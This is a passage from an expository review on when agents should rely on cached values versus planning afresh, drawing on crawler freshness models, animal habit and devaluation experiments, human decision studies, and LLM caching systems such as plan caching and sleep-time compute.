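The right penalty for a stale subgoal value depends on whether the changes since it was stored accumulate. As a battery wears out, each loss of capacity moves the true value of charge further from the stored one, so a very old value is probably worse than a slightly old one. But if the value depends on whether a car is in the yard, and the car comes and goes, the stored value may well be correct again after ten changes.

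In the model of hippocampal replay, gain is how much better the agent would behave with a corrected value, which neither penalty measures. *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation* (Yuan and Mattar, 2021) uses both gain and need to choose which past experiences a learning program should replay. Standard methods use only gain, usually estimated from how wrong the program's prediction was. Adding need significantly improved performance in a maze and a selection of Atari games.

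### Unreliable signs of change

Some websites notify crawlers when a page changes, which should save many visits. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that up to 53 percent of major search engines' crawling traffic goes to pages that haven't changed. Kolobov and colleagues assumed that these notices were complete and accurate for the pages that had them, about 4 percent of their 18.5 million pages. Busa-Fekete and colleagues tested the notices for these pages and found that fewer than one in five corresponded to a real change, and that fewer than half of the changes came with a notice. Part of the trouble is that there is no agreed definition of a change, so a website may send a notice about a corrected typo or a new advertisement that makes no difference to the search engine.

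An unreliable notice is still useful if the agent knows how unreliable it is. In the model of Busa-Fekete and colleagues, the chance that a copy is still fresh is

**P(fresh) = e<sup>−ατ</sup> × (ν/γ)<sup>n</sup>**

Here τ is the time since the last visit, n is the number of notices since then, α is the rate of changes that come without a notice, and ν/γ is the fraction of notices that are false alarms. Suppose the value of charge changes once in 100 days, half of the changes make a noise the robot can hear, and four in five noises are false alarms. Four days after a refresh, the value has a 98 percent chance of being correct if the robot has heard nothing, and a 78 percent chance if it has heard one noise. One noise lowers the chance as much as 45 days of silence, and makes a check well worth 1 point.

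In simulations, a crawler that used this formula nearly always did better than one that ignored notices and one that treated every notice as correct. The latter wasted visits on pages with many false alarms. A simpler crawler treated notices as correct for pages where they were mostly reliable and ignored them elsewhere. It came close to the best result when its estimates of their reliability were right, but its results worsened more when those estimates were wrong.

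The agent also has to estimate how often a value changes. Upadhyay, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Crawl*, point out that the solution of Azar and colleagues assumes this rate is known. Simply counting the refreshes that produce a new number gives too low a figure, because several changes between two refreshes look like one. Kolobov and colleagues use an estimate that corrects for this. For evenly spaced refreshes it reduces to

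**c = −ln(1 − fraction of refreshes that find a change) / T**

If the robot refreshes a value every 4.5 days and half of its refreshes find a change, simple counting gives one change every nine days, while the corrected estimate is one every 6.5 days. The estimate improves only while the robot keeps refreshing or checking the value. If it wrongly concludes that a value changes too often to be worth storing and stops checking, it will never find out that the value has become stable.

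## Do people and animals cache as the models predict?

An agent that caches decides whether to store a value and later, each time the value might apply, whether to rely on it or plan afresh. Most experiments with people and animals test only the second decision.

Whether an agent should build a stored value depends on the number of later uses, N, and the effort of building it, B. Once the value exists, the agent has spent B whatever it does next. If a lookup takes almost no time, the agent should then use the value whenever the planning it would save, S, exceeds the expected loss from a stale value, qL. A rat that acts on a stored value may therefore be choosing well even if the value was never worth building.

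Animals may seldom have to decide whether to build a cache. In model-free learning, an animal adjusts its stored values a little after every action, so B is close to zero. The decision matters more for an agent that has to plan or practise specially to fill its cache.

### The price of thinking time

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed a rule for when to rely on stored values. An animal should deliberate about an action only if

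**VPI > R̄ × τ**

VPI is the *value of perfect information*, the extra reward the animal can expect from learning the action's true value. τ is the time it takes to deliberate, and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time, which the animal can track with a running average of recent rewards. The right side is therefore the reward the animal gives up while it thinks.

To work out VPI, the animal needs to know how uncertain its stored values are. In the model, its habit system stores a probability distribution for the value of each action. Learning the true value helps only if it changes the choice, as with gain in the replay model. Let μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> be the average stored values of the best and second-best actions, and let x be the true value of the action in question. The gain from learning x is then

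- μ<sub>2</sub> − x, if the action looked best but x is below μ<sub>2</sub>
- x − μ<sub>1</sub>, if the action didn't look best but x is above μ<sub>1</sub>
- zero in all other cases.

VPI is the average of this gain over the possible values of x, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the household robot is at the foot of the stairs with a stored value of 5 for the corridor. The kitchen has a 25 percent chance of being worth 9 and a 75 percent chance of being worth 1, so its average value is 3. The robot would switch to the kitchen only if it learned that the kitchen was worth 9, and it would then gain 4 points. The value of perfect information (VPI) about the kitchen is therefore 0.25 × 4 = 1 point. If planning takes three minutes and the robot earns 0.2 points a minute, it gives up 0.6 points to plan, so planning is worthwhile. If it earns 0.5 points a minute, it would give up 1.5 points,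 so it should take the corridor without planning.

For a value that is either correct or stale, VPI equals qL, and R̄τ equals S. With the earlier figures, qL for a full charge is 0.8 and S is 10, so the robot should rely on the stored value. For the open back door, qL is 12, so it should plan.

The rule predicts more reliance on stored values when rewards are plentiful, because each minute of thought then gives up more points, but only if the possible loss from a stale value stays the same. The robot's loss from a stale value is mostly time spent stranded in the yard. If it earned twice as much per minute, the expected loss and the points given up by thinking would both double, and its decision wouldn't change.

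Keramati and colleagues show that the rule comes close to maximizing the animal's total discounted reward if the rule's assumptions hold. One is that deliberation takes a fixed time. Another, which they consider the most questionable, is that it always reveals the true value. Misleading instructions, for example, make a person's planning worse but don't change the uncertainty of their stored values, so under the rule the person would still plan just as often.

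*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal* proposed an earlier theory, in which the brain uses whichever system, planning or stored values, should be more accurate at the moment. Planning is uncertain because the brain can't search far enough ahead, and stored values are uncertain because experience is limited. The theory also predicts that habits become more likely as experience grows. But it doesn't count the time spent planning as a disadvantage, so it doesn't explain why a hurried animal would act on a stored value that it knows to be less accurate.

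In *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) object that Keramati's rule leads to a regress, because calculating whether thinking is worthwhile also takes thought. Keramati and colleagues argue that it takes very little, because the average gain has a simple formula and depends only on what the habit system already stores. Kool and colleagues propose instead that the brain learns from experience how much reward it gets from planning and from habit in a given task, subtracts a penalty for the effort of planning, and uses the better one.

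Both proposals require the brain to weigh effort and reward on one scale, which critics doubt it has. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) replies that an agent could use a common scale while learning which method to use, without consulting that scale at the moment of choice.

### Planning part of the way

Keramati's rule either searches an action's consequences fully or doesn't search them at all. Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, let the agent stop anywhere in between and use a stored value from there on. A path that it has followed for two steps, to a situation s, has the value

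**r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>V(s)**

Here r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub> are the rewards on those two steps, V(s) is the stored value of s, and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of weight that remains after each further step. If γ is 0.9, the stored value counts for 81 percent after two steps and 73 percent after three, so each further step of search makes the total depend a little less on a stored value that may be wrong.

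The agent repeats three operations:

1. For each path, it estimates how much reward it could expect to gain from searching one step further, given that the new information might change its choice.
2. It picks the path with the highest estimate and compares this figure with the reward it would give up during one more step of search.
3. If the estimate is higher, it searches that step and starts again. Otherwise it stops and chooses an action.

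Suppose the robot has looked two steps along the kitchen route, which now seems worth 4 points, while the corridor is worth 5. The stored value at the end of the kitchen route has a standard deviation of 4 points. This contributes 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 points of uncertainty now, and would contribute 2.92 after one more step. Looking one step further could therefore shift the estimate for the kitchen route, with a standard deviation of √(3.24<sup>2</sup> − 2.92<sup>2</sup>), or about 1.4 points. If the shift is normally distributed, that step is worth about 0.2 points. If the kitchen route had seemed worth only 1 point, the same step would be worth about 0.001 points, because it would almost never change the choice.

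The agent can also cache these estimates. A path's estimate stays the same until a new search changes that path or the leading alternatives, so the agent seldom has to recalculate many estimates.

Sezener and colleagues tried the method in a simulated seven-by-seven grid, with the agent in the centre and the goal in one corner. An agent with no experience searched almost equally in all directions. After ten practice runs from each square, the agent's stored values were still imperfect, but it searched mostly towards the goal. So better stored values improved the planning as well as replacing part of it.

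People seem to combine search and stored values in this way. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) found that people looked fewer steps ahead under time pressure. The method predicts this when each step of search gives up more reward.

### Food that rats no longer want

The oldest test of stored values is *outcome devaluation*. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by teaching it an aversion to the taste, and put the rat back with the lever. The lever no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn from new presses that the food has become worthless. It should press less if it plans, but keep pressing as before if it relies on a stored value.

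Adams found that after moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. According to Keramati and colleagues, a long series of experiments has replicated this finding.

Their rule reproduces the pattern. Early in training, the rat's stored values are uncertain, so VPI is high and the rat plans. With practice, this uncertainty shrinks until VPI is too low to justify planning. The rat then stops planning, so it doesn't connect its loss of appetite with the lever. Its confidence comes from the training period, when the lever always led to food it wanted. In the payoff formula, q has jumped to 1, but the rat's estimate of q is still close to zero. Checking the stored value before using it might detect the change, but the rule doesn't include such a check.

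Rats in a maze also give some sign that they stop planning. At a junction, a rat often pauses and turns its head from one path to the other before choosing. Researchers interpret these pauses as deliberation, and the pauses become much less frequent after long training.

The rule also predicts that rats choosing between two equally good rewards should remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. The stored distributions for the two actions keep overlapping, so learning the true value of either could still change the choice, and VPI stays high. Experiments have found that rats do remain sensitive in this case.

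Overtraining seems to change which system controls a rat's behaviour without erasing the knowledge needed for planning. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which researchers damaged parts of rats' striatum, a region deep in the brain. Rats with damage to its outer part adjusted to devaluation even after overtraining, while rats with damage to a neighbouring part failed to adjust.

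However, a rat that stops pressing may still be using a cache. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues show that an agent can store predictions of where its actions lead, instead of storing their value. The value of a situation s is then

**V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)**

M(s, s′) is the stored number of times the agent expects to visit situation s′ after s, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the current reward there. If the corridor leads to an expected 0.9 visits to the dock, and the dock is worth 5 points, the corridor is worth 4.5. If the dock becomes worthless, the robot multiplies 0.9 by zero and stops going there, without searching any paths. But if a laundry basket blocks the corridor, the 0.9 is out of date, and the robot will keep going that way until it updates the number. So an animal that responds to devaluation can't be relying on a stored total value, but it isn't necessarily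 planning afresh.

The evidence from people is less consistent. *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing* describes overtrained people, like overtrained rats, as insensitive to devaluation. But in 2018, de Wit and colleagues reported that overtraining had repeatedly failed to produce habits in people. More recently, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reported success with a task in which people respond whenever they like instead of in separate trials.

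The failures may have occurred because people concentrate on the task in a laboratory and plan more than they would at home. They are also consistent with the cost-benefit models. If a task has two buttons and plenty of time, planning takes almost no effort, so S is close to zero and even a small risk of error makes planning worthwhile. The failures are therefore better evidence against the idea that repetition alone creates habits than against Keramati's rule. But such experiments can't easily refute the rule unless they also measure how long deliberation takes and how much reward the subject loses by deliberating.

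### Raised stakes

Another way to test the models is to change how much a person can lose by not planning. Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, did this with two versions of a choice task.

In the original version, participants choose one of two spaceships. Each ship has its own usual planet but flies to the other one 30 percent of the time. On the planet, participants choose between two aliens, whose chances of giving treasure drift slowly over the experiment. Suppose a ship goes to its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure there. Someone who relies on stored values will tend to take the same ship again, because it led to a reward. Someone who plans will switch, because the other ship is more likely to reach that planet. People's choices show a mixture of both.

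Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) showed that planning earns almost no extra reward in this task, partly because the treasure gives too little information about which alien is better. Among 197 participants, planning and reward had a correlation of only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

They therefore designed a second version, in which planning earns more reward. Each trial starts with one of two pairs of spaceships. Each pair has one ship for each planet, and a ship always reaches its planet. The aliens give varying amounts of treasure instead of all or nothing. A participant who plans can use what they learned with one pair when the other appears, while one who relies on stored values has to learn about each pair separately. Among 184 participants, the correlation between planning and reward was 0.55.

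In the 2017 experiments, a cue at the start of each trial showed participants whether the rewards would be normal or five times as large. Participants planned more when the stakes were high in the version of the task where planning increases reward, but the stakes made no difference in the original version.

The cost-benefit account predicts both results. Raising the stakes multiplies L by five but leaves the work of planning unchanged. In the original task, relying on stored values loses almost nothing, so qL stays near zero even when multiplied by five. If participants had thought harder whenever a lot of money was involved, they would have planned more in both versions.

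Kool and colleagues argue that Keramati's rule doesn't immediately explain these results, because a cue about the stakes leaves the uncertainty of stored values unchanged. But the rule could explain them if the brain rescaled its stored values for each trial. Multiplying the values and their uncertainty by five would make VPI five times as large. The value of time would hardly change, since it is an average over many trials. The experiments don't show whether the brain does this or learns from experience when planning is worthwhile.

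They also do not establish that any part of the brain chooses between two systems. *Hierarchical Action Control* calls this an open question and points out that it is hard to tell what people learn in multistage tasks. People may not represent the ships and planets as the experimenters' models assume.

Other experiments have made planning harder. In one that Kool and colleagues describe, participants did the spaceship task while keeping two numbers in mind, and on those trials they showed almost no sign of planning. In another, experimenters used magnetic pulses to disrupt a part of the frontal cortex involved in mental control, and participants relied more on habit. Both results fit the idea that people choose to plan less when planning takes more effort, but they would also occur if people always planned when they could and relied on habit when they couldn't.

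In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, participants tended to plan more as the task became more complex, but fell back on stored values when complexity and uncertainty were both high. More complexity should raise S and favour caching, but it may also make a stored value less reliable. Unless these effects are measured separately, either result could fit the models.

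### Thinking time in chess

Laboratory tasks are simple, and few participants become experts in them. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 12 million games on Lichess, a website that records how long players spend on each move.

They used the chess program Stockfish to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking. Stockfish rates a position quickly with a neural network, then improves on that rating by searching through possible moves and replies. For each position, they measured the benefit of computation as the difference in quality between the move Stockfish chose after searching one move ahead and the move it chose after searching 15 ahead. By this measure, thinking has no benefit in a complicated position if searching one move ahead already finds the best move.

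Players thought longer in positions where computation had a greater benefit, and the relationship was stronger in better players. It was also stronger when the researchers estimated that benefit using only information that players had at the time. This makes sense because a player has to decide how long to think without knowing what the thinking will reveal.

Time has a different value in chess than in Keramati's rule. A player loses the game if the clock runs out, and isn't trying to win as much as possible per minute. Spending 30 seconds now leaves 30 seconds fewer for later positions, so the value of those seconds depends on how much time remains and how useful it will be. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues measured how losing time affects players' results under different time limits, and a simple model based on these measurements reproduced the main features of how players spent their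 time.

The study supports the idea that people think longer when it is likely to improve their choice, but it only indirectly concerns cached values, because the quick ratings came from Stockfish, and a grandmaster and a beginner have very different stored knowledge about the same position. The study also didn't assign players to positions at random, so some other feature of those positions could have slowed the players down. The researchers got similar results, though, when they calculated the benefit in several other ways.

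### Stored routes and stored goals

The experiments so far concern whether people use values they already have. A few others give some indication of what they choose to store.

In *Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies*, Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015) gave people a task that required planning several moves ahead. Participants divided it into subgoals in a way that reduced the computation almost as much as possible, which agrees with Correa and colleagues' tests of subgoal choice. Within each part, however, participants often searched only some of the options, and stopped considering a path as soon as it led to a large loss, even when better outcomes lay beyond it.

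They also developed favourite sequences of moves for reaching a subgoal and reused them. In *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, a commentary on the study, Daniel and colleagues (2015) compare this to travelling across London. Someone who works near Tottenham Court Road may use the familiar route there as part of a trip to the cinema, while someone who is often at Victoria may take a different line.

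Participants reused different sequences depending on their early experience with the task. They seem to have stored the sequences that happened to work early on. If they had stored the ones they would need most often, people doing the same task should have stored similar sequences. Keeping what worked early may still be sensible, since finding the best set of sequences would take more computation. But participants stored moves, and a person can reuse a sequence of moves without storing the value of the state it leads to.

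Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, came closest to testing whether people cache the value of a subgoal. They proposed that people can select a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who habitually exercises after work may go to the gym without considering whether it is the best use of the evening, and still find a new route when the usual road is closed. The household robot would do the same if it used a stored value to decide to charge and then planned its way around the laundry basket. In their experiment, past rewards influenced which goals people chose.

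Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, tested whether such a goal habit lasts after the rewards stop. They showed 86 people a field of moving coloured shapes. On each trial, a symbol indicated whether to report the main colour, the main shape or the direction of motion. For one of these rules, chosen at random for each person, a correct answer had an 85 percent chance of earning 50 cents, compared with 15 percent for the other two. Only one block of trials counted for payment. After six blocks and a short break, participants did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer earn money.

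Participants were still better at the rule that had brought high rewards. Their odds of answering correctly were 1.15 times as high as for the other rules, and they responded 1.7 percent faster. The researchers found no sign that participants had simply become better at seeing the relevant feature, since accuracy had improved at about the same rate for all three rules.

A habit should also make it harder to do something else. While rewards were available, participants took about 1.5 percent longer to apply another rule when it alternated with the high-reward one. That difference disappeared once the rewards stopped, and switching away from the high-reward rule was never reliably slower than switching between the other two.

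So past reward had a lasting benefit without a detectable loss of flexibility. This is limited evidence for a cached value, because the symbol showed participants which goal to pursue on every trial. They never had to decide whether the well-rewarded rule was still worth following, which is when a stale value would have led them to the wrong goal.

### Repetition without a calculation

People may also repeat an action just because they have done it often. The psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed this more than a century ago as the *law of exercise*, alongside his better-known law that rewarded actions become more likely.

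Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, tested a model that includes both. It counts how often a person has chosen each sequence of actions, and multiplies that tendency by the evidence about expected reward:

**probability of a sequence ∝ evidence from expected reward × tendency from past choices**

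In a simplified version, suppose the robot has taken the corridor 60 times and the kitchen 20 times, and its tendency to repeat each choice is proportional to these counts. If past choices favour the corridor by three to one and expected reward favours the kitchen by two to one, the combined odds are 1.5 to 1 for the corridor, so the robot takes it 60 percent of the time. With equal counts, it would take the corridor only a third of the time. The calculation includes neither the time nor the effort of planning, although an observer might conclude that the robot was accepting a slightly worse route to save planning.

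Legler and colleagues had 70 participants move a character around a five-by-five grid. In each trial, participants had six seconds to make four moves, each of which gained or lost points. They tried to finish as close as possible to a target score. Matching it exactly earned a reward of 100, which fell by 2 for every point of difference. The screen always marked a default route, and participants knew how many points it would bring on average.

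The default route was among the best options in about 44 percent of the 320 trials. In the rest, another route matched the target better, but the default still earned at least about half of the maximum reward. In half of the blocks, the default also had a 25 percent chance of earning a bonus. The layout of the points and the target kept changing, so always repeating one route was a poor strategy.

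The model that combined expected reward with repetition explained the choices best, although the strength of the repetition bias varied greatly between people. Repetition therefore influenced the choices alongside reward, but the experiment doesn't show that repetition alone accounts for them. When asked about their strategy, 22 participants said that they used the default when it came close enough to the target and otherwise searched for another route. A cost-benefit rule would lead to the same strategy when people have only six seconds to think.

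Practice may also have made the default easier to carry out. The default would then have saved more time late in the experiment than at the start, so people who weighed its advantages and disadvantages would also have used it more often. Legler and colleagues' model counts choices and doesn't measure these time savings separately.

Repetition can explain the devaluation results, too. A rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times tends strongly to press it again, however little it values the food. If it has pressed two levers equally often, past choices favour neither, so the change in value can determine which one it presses. Keramati's rule makes the same predictions for different reasons. But the count of past choices is the same whether the stakes are high or low, so repetition by itself can't explain why raised stakes led to more planning in only one version of the spaceship task.

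### Which quantities the experiments varied

| Experiment | What changed | Quantity in the payoff formula |
|---|---|---|
| Devaluing a rat's food | Length of training, then the worth of the food | Past uses and the rat's estimate of q, then q itself |
| Raising stakes in the spaceship task | Size of the rewards | L |
| Keeping numbers in mind | Effort of planning | S |
| Making a task more complex | Complexity and uncertainty | S and q together |
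| Online chess | Board position and time limit, without random assignment | qL and the price of time |
| Rewarding one rule | Past reward for a goal | None directly |
| Marking a default route | Distance between the default and the target | L, while past uses accumulate |

The predicted effect of the expected loss has the best support, because Kool and colleagues changed the stakes while keeping the rest of the task the same. The evidence on the saving is harder to interpret, because most ways of making planning harder also change how well people can plan.

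None of these experiments varied recurrence, N, on its own. Long training gives an animal many past uses, from which it might infer that it will need the value again. But training also makes the stored value more certain and the action more familiar, so any of the three could explain why the animal relies on the stored value. Participants in the spaceship and grid tasks had no reason to expect that some values would be useful much longer than others. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* models how people group places into regions but leaves the storing of frequently used routes, such as from the bed to the bedroom door, to future work.

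Few experiments have directly tested the effect of how quickly stored values go out of date, either. Dolan and Dayan suggest that participants in one maze experiment may have kept planning because the mazes kept changing, which would have kept their stored values unreliable. This explanation fits the models, but comparing the experiment with others can't isolate the effect of the rate of change, because the experiments also differed in other ways.

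## Do AI systems that reuse past computation gain what the models predict?

Running a large language model takes a lot of computation, so engineers have built many systems that store its results for reuse. The systems below store inferences about a text or plans for a type of request, not the value of a subgoal. They therefore test only the models' predictions about computation, namely whether reuse saves at least as much as it took to create the stored results. They also show how often reuse leads to a wrong answer, but not how much an agent would lose by acting on one.

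### Reasoning before the question arrives

A language model usually reasons about a document only when someone asks a question about it, and it repeats much of this reasoning for the next question. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models read a text while idle and write down inferences that might be useful later. The models then answered questions using these notes instead of the original text. In one text, a child has 33 building blocks, five stuffed animals, and twice as many action figures as blocks and stuffed animals combined. A model can work out beforehand that there are 76 action figures, then use this number to answer several questions about the toys.

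For the main tests, Lin and colleagues split mathematics problems into a background text and a final question. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 7,500 school problems, and four models that reason at length before answering (o1, o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) on 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With notes, the models needed only about a fifth as many tokens at question time to reach the same accuracy, although o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13 percent on the school problems and 18 percent on the competition problems. Stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the saving may differ today.

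The model did slightly worse with notes than without them when it could use many tokens at question time. Lin and colleagues suggest that the notes contained distracting material unrelated to the question. They found the same pattern when they gave an agent 33 programming tasks. With a small token budget, preparation reduced the tokens needed at question time by up to a third, but with a large budget the agent did better without preparation. They scored the agent on whether it changed the right files, not on whether its code worked.

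### How many questions make preparation worthwhile?

The fivefold saving counts only the tokens a model uses after the question arrives. To include the preparation, Lin and colleagues used 1,595 texts with an average of 11 questions each. They set the price of a token used at question time to ten times that of one used in preparation, since fast answers can be roughly ten times as expensive. Preparation cut the average cost per question by up to a factor of 2.5 when each text had ten questions, but was less favourable when there were only a few.

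These results give a rough break-even point, if the factor of 2.5 is relative to answering every question from scratch. If a fresh answer takes 1 unit of compute, the average with preparation is 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 units, so ten questions take 4 units in all. If each prepared answer takes a fifth as much compute as a fresh one, the ten answers use 2 units and the preparation uses the other 2. Each prepared answer then saves 0.8 units, so the preparation breaks even after 2 / 0.8 = 2.5 questions and yields a net saving from the third question on.

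The fivefold saving comes from tests with one question per text and may not hold exactly here. But the preparation can't take more than the full 4 units, so the break-even point is no later than the fourth question.

The estimate depends heavily on the low price of idle tokens. At full price, the same preparation would cost 20 units instead of 2 and would take 25 questions to break even. Answering ten questions would then cost more than twice as much with preparation as without it.

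*Rethinking Retrieval in the Long-Context Era* (2026) does a similar calculation but solves for the price instead of the number of questions. It describes a system that builds an index of each document and uses it to select the passages that the answering model has to read. On one set of documents, 64 indexes served 887 questions, about 14 each, and building them took 2,209 tokens per question. The system saves money if

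**price of a reading token / price of a preparation token > (building tokens + selection tokens) / reading tokens saved**

All quantities on the right are per question. More questions per document mean fewer building tokens per question, so the system can save money even with a smaller price difference.

The notes also helped more when the question was easy to predict. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability that another language model assigned to each question after reading the text. One highly predictable question asked how many grapes the owner of a field could harvest in two years, after a text that said the field was harvested every 12 months. A much less predictable one mentioned a 48-minute coffee stop that wasn't in the text. In the payoff formula, unpredictable questions lower N because the model uses fewer of its stored inferences. But the predictable questions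 were also much simpler, which could account for part of the difference.

*Panini* (2026) applies the same principle to a memory that grows over time. Its system does extra work when it stores what it has read, arranging it as linked questions and answers. On six sets of questions, the system read 2 to 30 times fewer tokens per answer than competing systems and had the best average performance. This result supports the idea that preparation reduces later work, but it comes from a new method and does not replicate the earlier experiment.

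### Finding a plan to reuse

The system in *Agentic Plan Caching* stores plans under keywords. To find Costco's working capital ratio for 2019, for example, an agent looks up the company's current assets and current liabilities and divides the assets by the liabilities. The system removes the company and the year from this plan and stores the rest under "working capital ratio". When someone asks for Best Buy's ratio in 2021, a small language model extracts the same keyword, and another small model fills in the new details.

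The system reuses a plan only if the keywords match exactly. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company accounts, 46 percent of requests found a match. Caching cut the total cost from $4.03 to $1.86 but also lowered accuracy from 91 to 85.5 percent. Across five sets of tasks, it cut the average cost by 50 percent, and the agents kept 97 percent of the accuracy they had without the cache.

Part of the saving comes from using a cheaper model. GPT-4o writes the fresh plans, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose tokens cost less than a tenth as much, adapts the stored ones. Alone, Llama answered only 54 percent of the FinanceBench questions correctly, so the stored plans let it do work it would otherwise have done badly. The results don't show how much an agent would save if the same model wrote and adapted the plans.

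Looser matching finds more plans to reuse but also more unsuitable ones:

| Keyword similarity required | Requests matched | Total cost | Accuracy | Highest worthwhile loss per extra wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | – | $4.03 | 91% | – |
| Exact match | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% | 9.8 fresh answers |
| Over 80% | 54% | $1.15 | 83% | 7.0 fresh answers |
| Over 60% | 64% | $0.93 | 77% | 0.9 fresh answers |

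The last column is a new calculation that compares each row with the one above it. Exact matching saves 54 percent of the cost of a fresh answer on each question but adds 5.5 wrong answers per 100 questions, so it is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than 0.54 / 0.055, or about 9.8, times the cost of a fresh answer. Lowering the requirement from 80 to 60 percent is worthwhile only if that loss is less than the cost of one fresh answer.

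A fresh answer cost a few cents, so someone who would lose a dollar on each wrong figure would do better without this cache. The result depends heavily on which small model adapts the plans, though. With Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 90 percent and the cost was $1.66, which raises the limit from 9.8 to about 59 fresh answers. The higher limit is very uncertain because it depends on a one-point difference in accuracy.

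Requests had to recur before the cache became useful. In one run, 14 percent of requests in the first fifth found a match, compared with 48 percent over the whole run. A cache of 50 plans worked almost as well as one of 100 because it already covered nearly every keyword. Even with a million entries, exact matching took less than 0.0001 seconds and looser matching about 0.15 seconds, so the utility problem hardly arises here.

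### When most requests are new

*A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* describes another way to find a match. Its system classifies a request, for instance as a booking or a search, removes details such as dates and cities, and compares the remaining words with earlier requests of the same class. A request for a ticket from Hefei to Beijing therefore matches one for a ticket from Changsha to Shanghai. If the similarity score is at least 0.75, the system reuses the old plan with the new details.

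In tests on requests to a personal assistant, the system found a match for 95.1 percent of the requests that could reuse a plan, and 99.3 percent of its matches were correct. In 93 of 100 trials, a reused plan led to the same response as a fresh one. Calculated planning time fell by 93 percent.

However, the requests in the test were unusually repetitive. The published rates imply that 2,590 of the 2,644 requests, or 98 percent, could reuse an earlier plan. *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent* estimates that only about 30 percent of requests to such assistants are identical or similar to earlier ones. If 30 percent of requests were reusable and the system detected the same share of them as in the test, planning time would fall by about 28 percent.

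Wrong matches would also become more common. The published rates imply that 54 of the test requests needed a new plan, and that the system wrongly reused an old one for 17 of them. If 70 percent of requests needed a new plan and the system made this mistake at the same rate, about 22 percent of all requests would get an unsuitable plan, and 44 percent of its matches would be wrong. That error rate comes from only 54 requests, so the true rate could be quite different. The time calculation also leaves out L in the payoff formula, because it treats a wrong match as if the system wrote a fresh plan, when the user would get a wrong response.

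More accurate matching can also be faster. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that a classifier with 22 million parameters sorted requests into eight categories with 91 percent accuracy. A language model with 20 billion parameters classified 69 percent correctly and took more than 700 times as long.

Some agents may also have more repetition to exploit than we would expect from a list of separate requests. *AgenticCache* (2026) found that agents acting in simulated or physical surroundings often choose the same next plan after a given plan. Its system stores these pairs of plans so the agent doesn't have to call a language model at every step.

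### When the user changes the goal

Suppose an agent has filtered hotels by location and then by rating when the traveller asks to stay near the airport instead. The agent must decide which stored results to keep. Chowdhury (2026), in *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision*, compared several ways of making that decision in 1,080 simulated travel-planning cases.

Starting over always gave a correct result and used 119 units on average. Reusing everything gave a correct result in 67 percent of cases. The third method, a fixed rule, repairs or discards a result if it or anything it was based on depends on the change, and keeps it otherwise. This method was always correct and used 68 units on average, 43 percent fewer than starting over.

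The 67 percent follows from the design of the test. In exactly one third of the cases, the traveller replaced their preferences, which made the stored results stale, so reusing everything failed. In the rest, only the required level of detail changed, so the earlier results stayed valid and reusing everything succeeded. A different mix of cases would have given a different percentage.

The rule's perfect score also relies on the simulation recording which of the traveller's requirements each result depends on. Chowdhury points out that the method can fail if an agent doesn't record some of these dependencies. The agent could treat every result with unknown dependencies as stale, but would then discard some valid work.

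When GPT-4o assessed each stored result separately, it never kept a stale one, but it discarded so many valid ones that it achieved only 44 percent of the possible saving. When it only classified the type of change the traveller had made, and a fixed rule worked out the consequences, it achieved 90 percent of the possible saving on reworded requests and was still always correct.

Judging results one at a time is difficult because a result can be stale even if its own requirement hasn't changed. The traveller still wants a highly rated hotel, but the rating filter was applied to hotels in the wrong area. Chowdhury proved that no fixed policy that looks only at a result's own requirement can always both avoid stale results and find the correct plan that takes the least work.

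A second test had 188 cases with more complicated dependencies. GPT-4o kept 30 stale results when it judged each one separately, and achieved 28 percent of the possible saving. When it was also told whether each result's inputs were still valid, it kept only two stale results and achieved 52 percent. When it was instead asked a single question about what had changed, it kept none and achieved the full saving, as did two other models. Chowdhury wrote the changes from templates or had them reworded, so changes described by real users may be harder to interpret.

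Old text can also mislead an agent whose stored work is still useful. In 120 runs with GPT-5, the agent passed 11 percent of tasks whether it started over or kept its work along with the full conversation. When it kept its work but replaced the conversation with a summary of what it had done and still had to do, it passed 52 percent.

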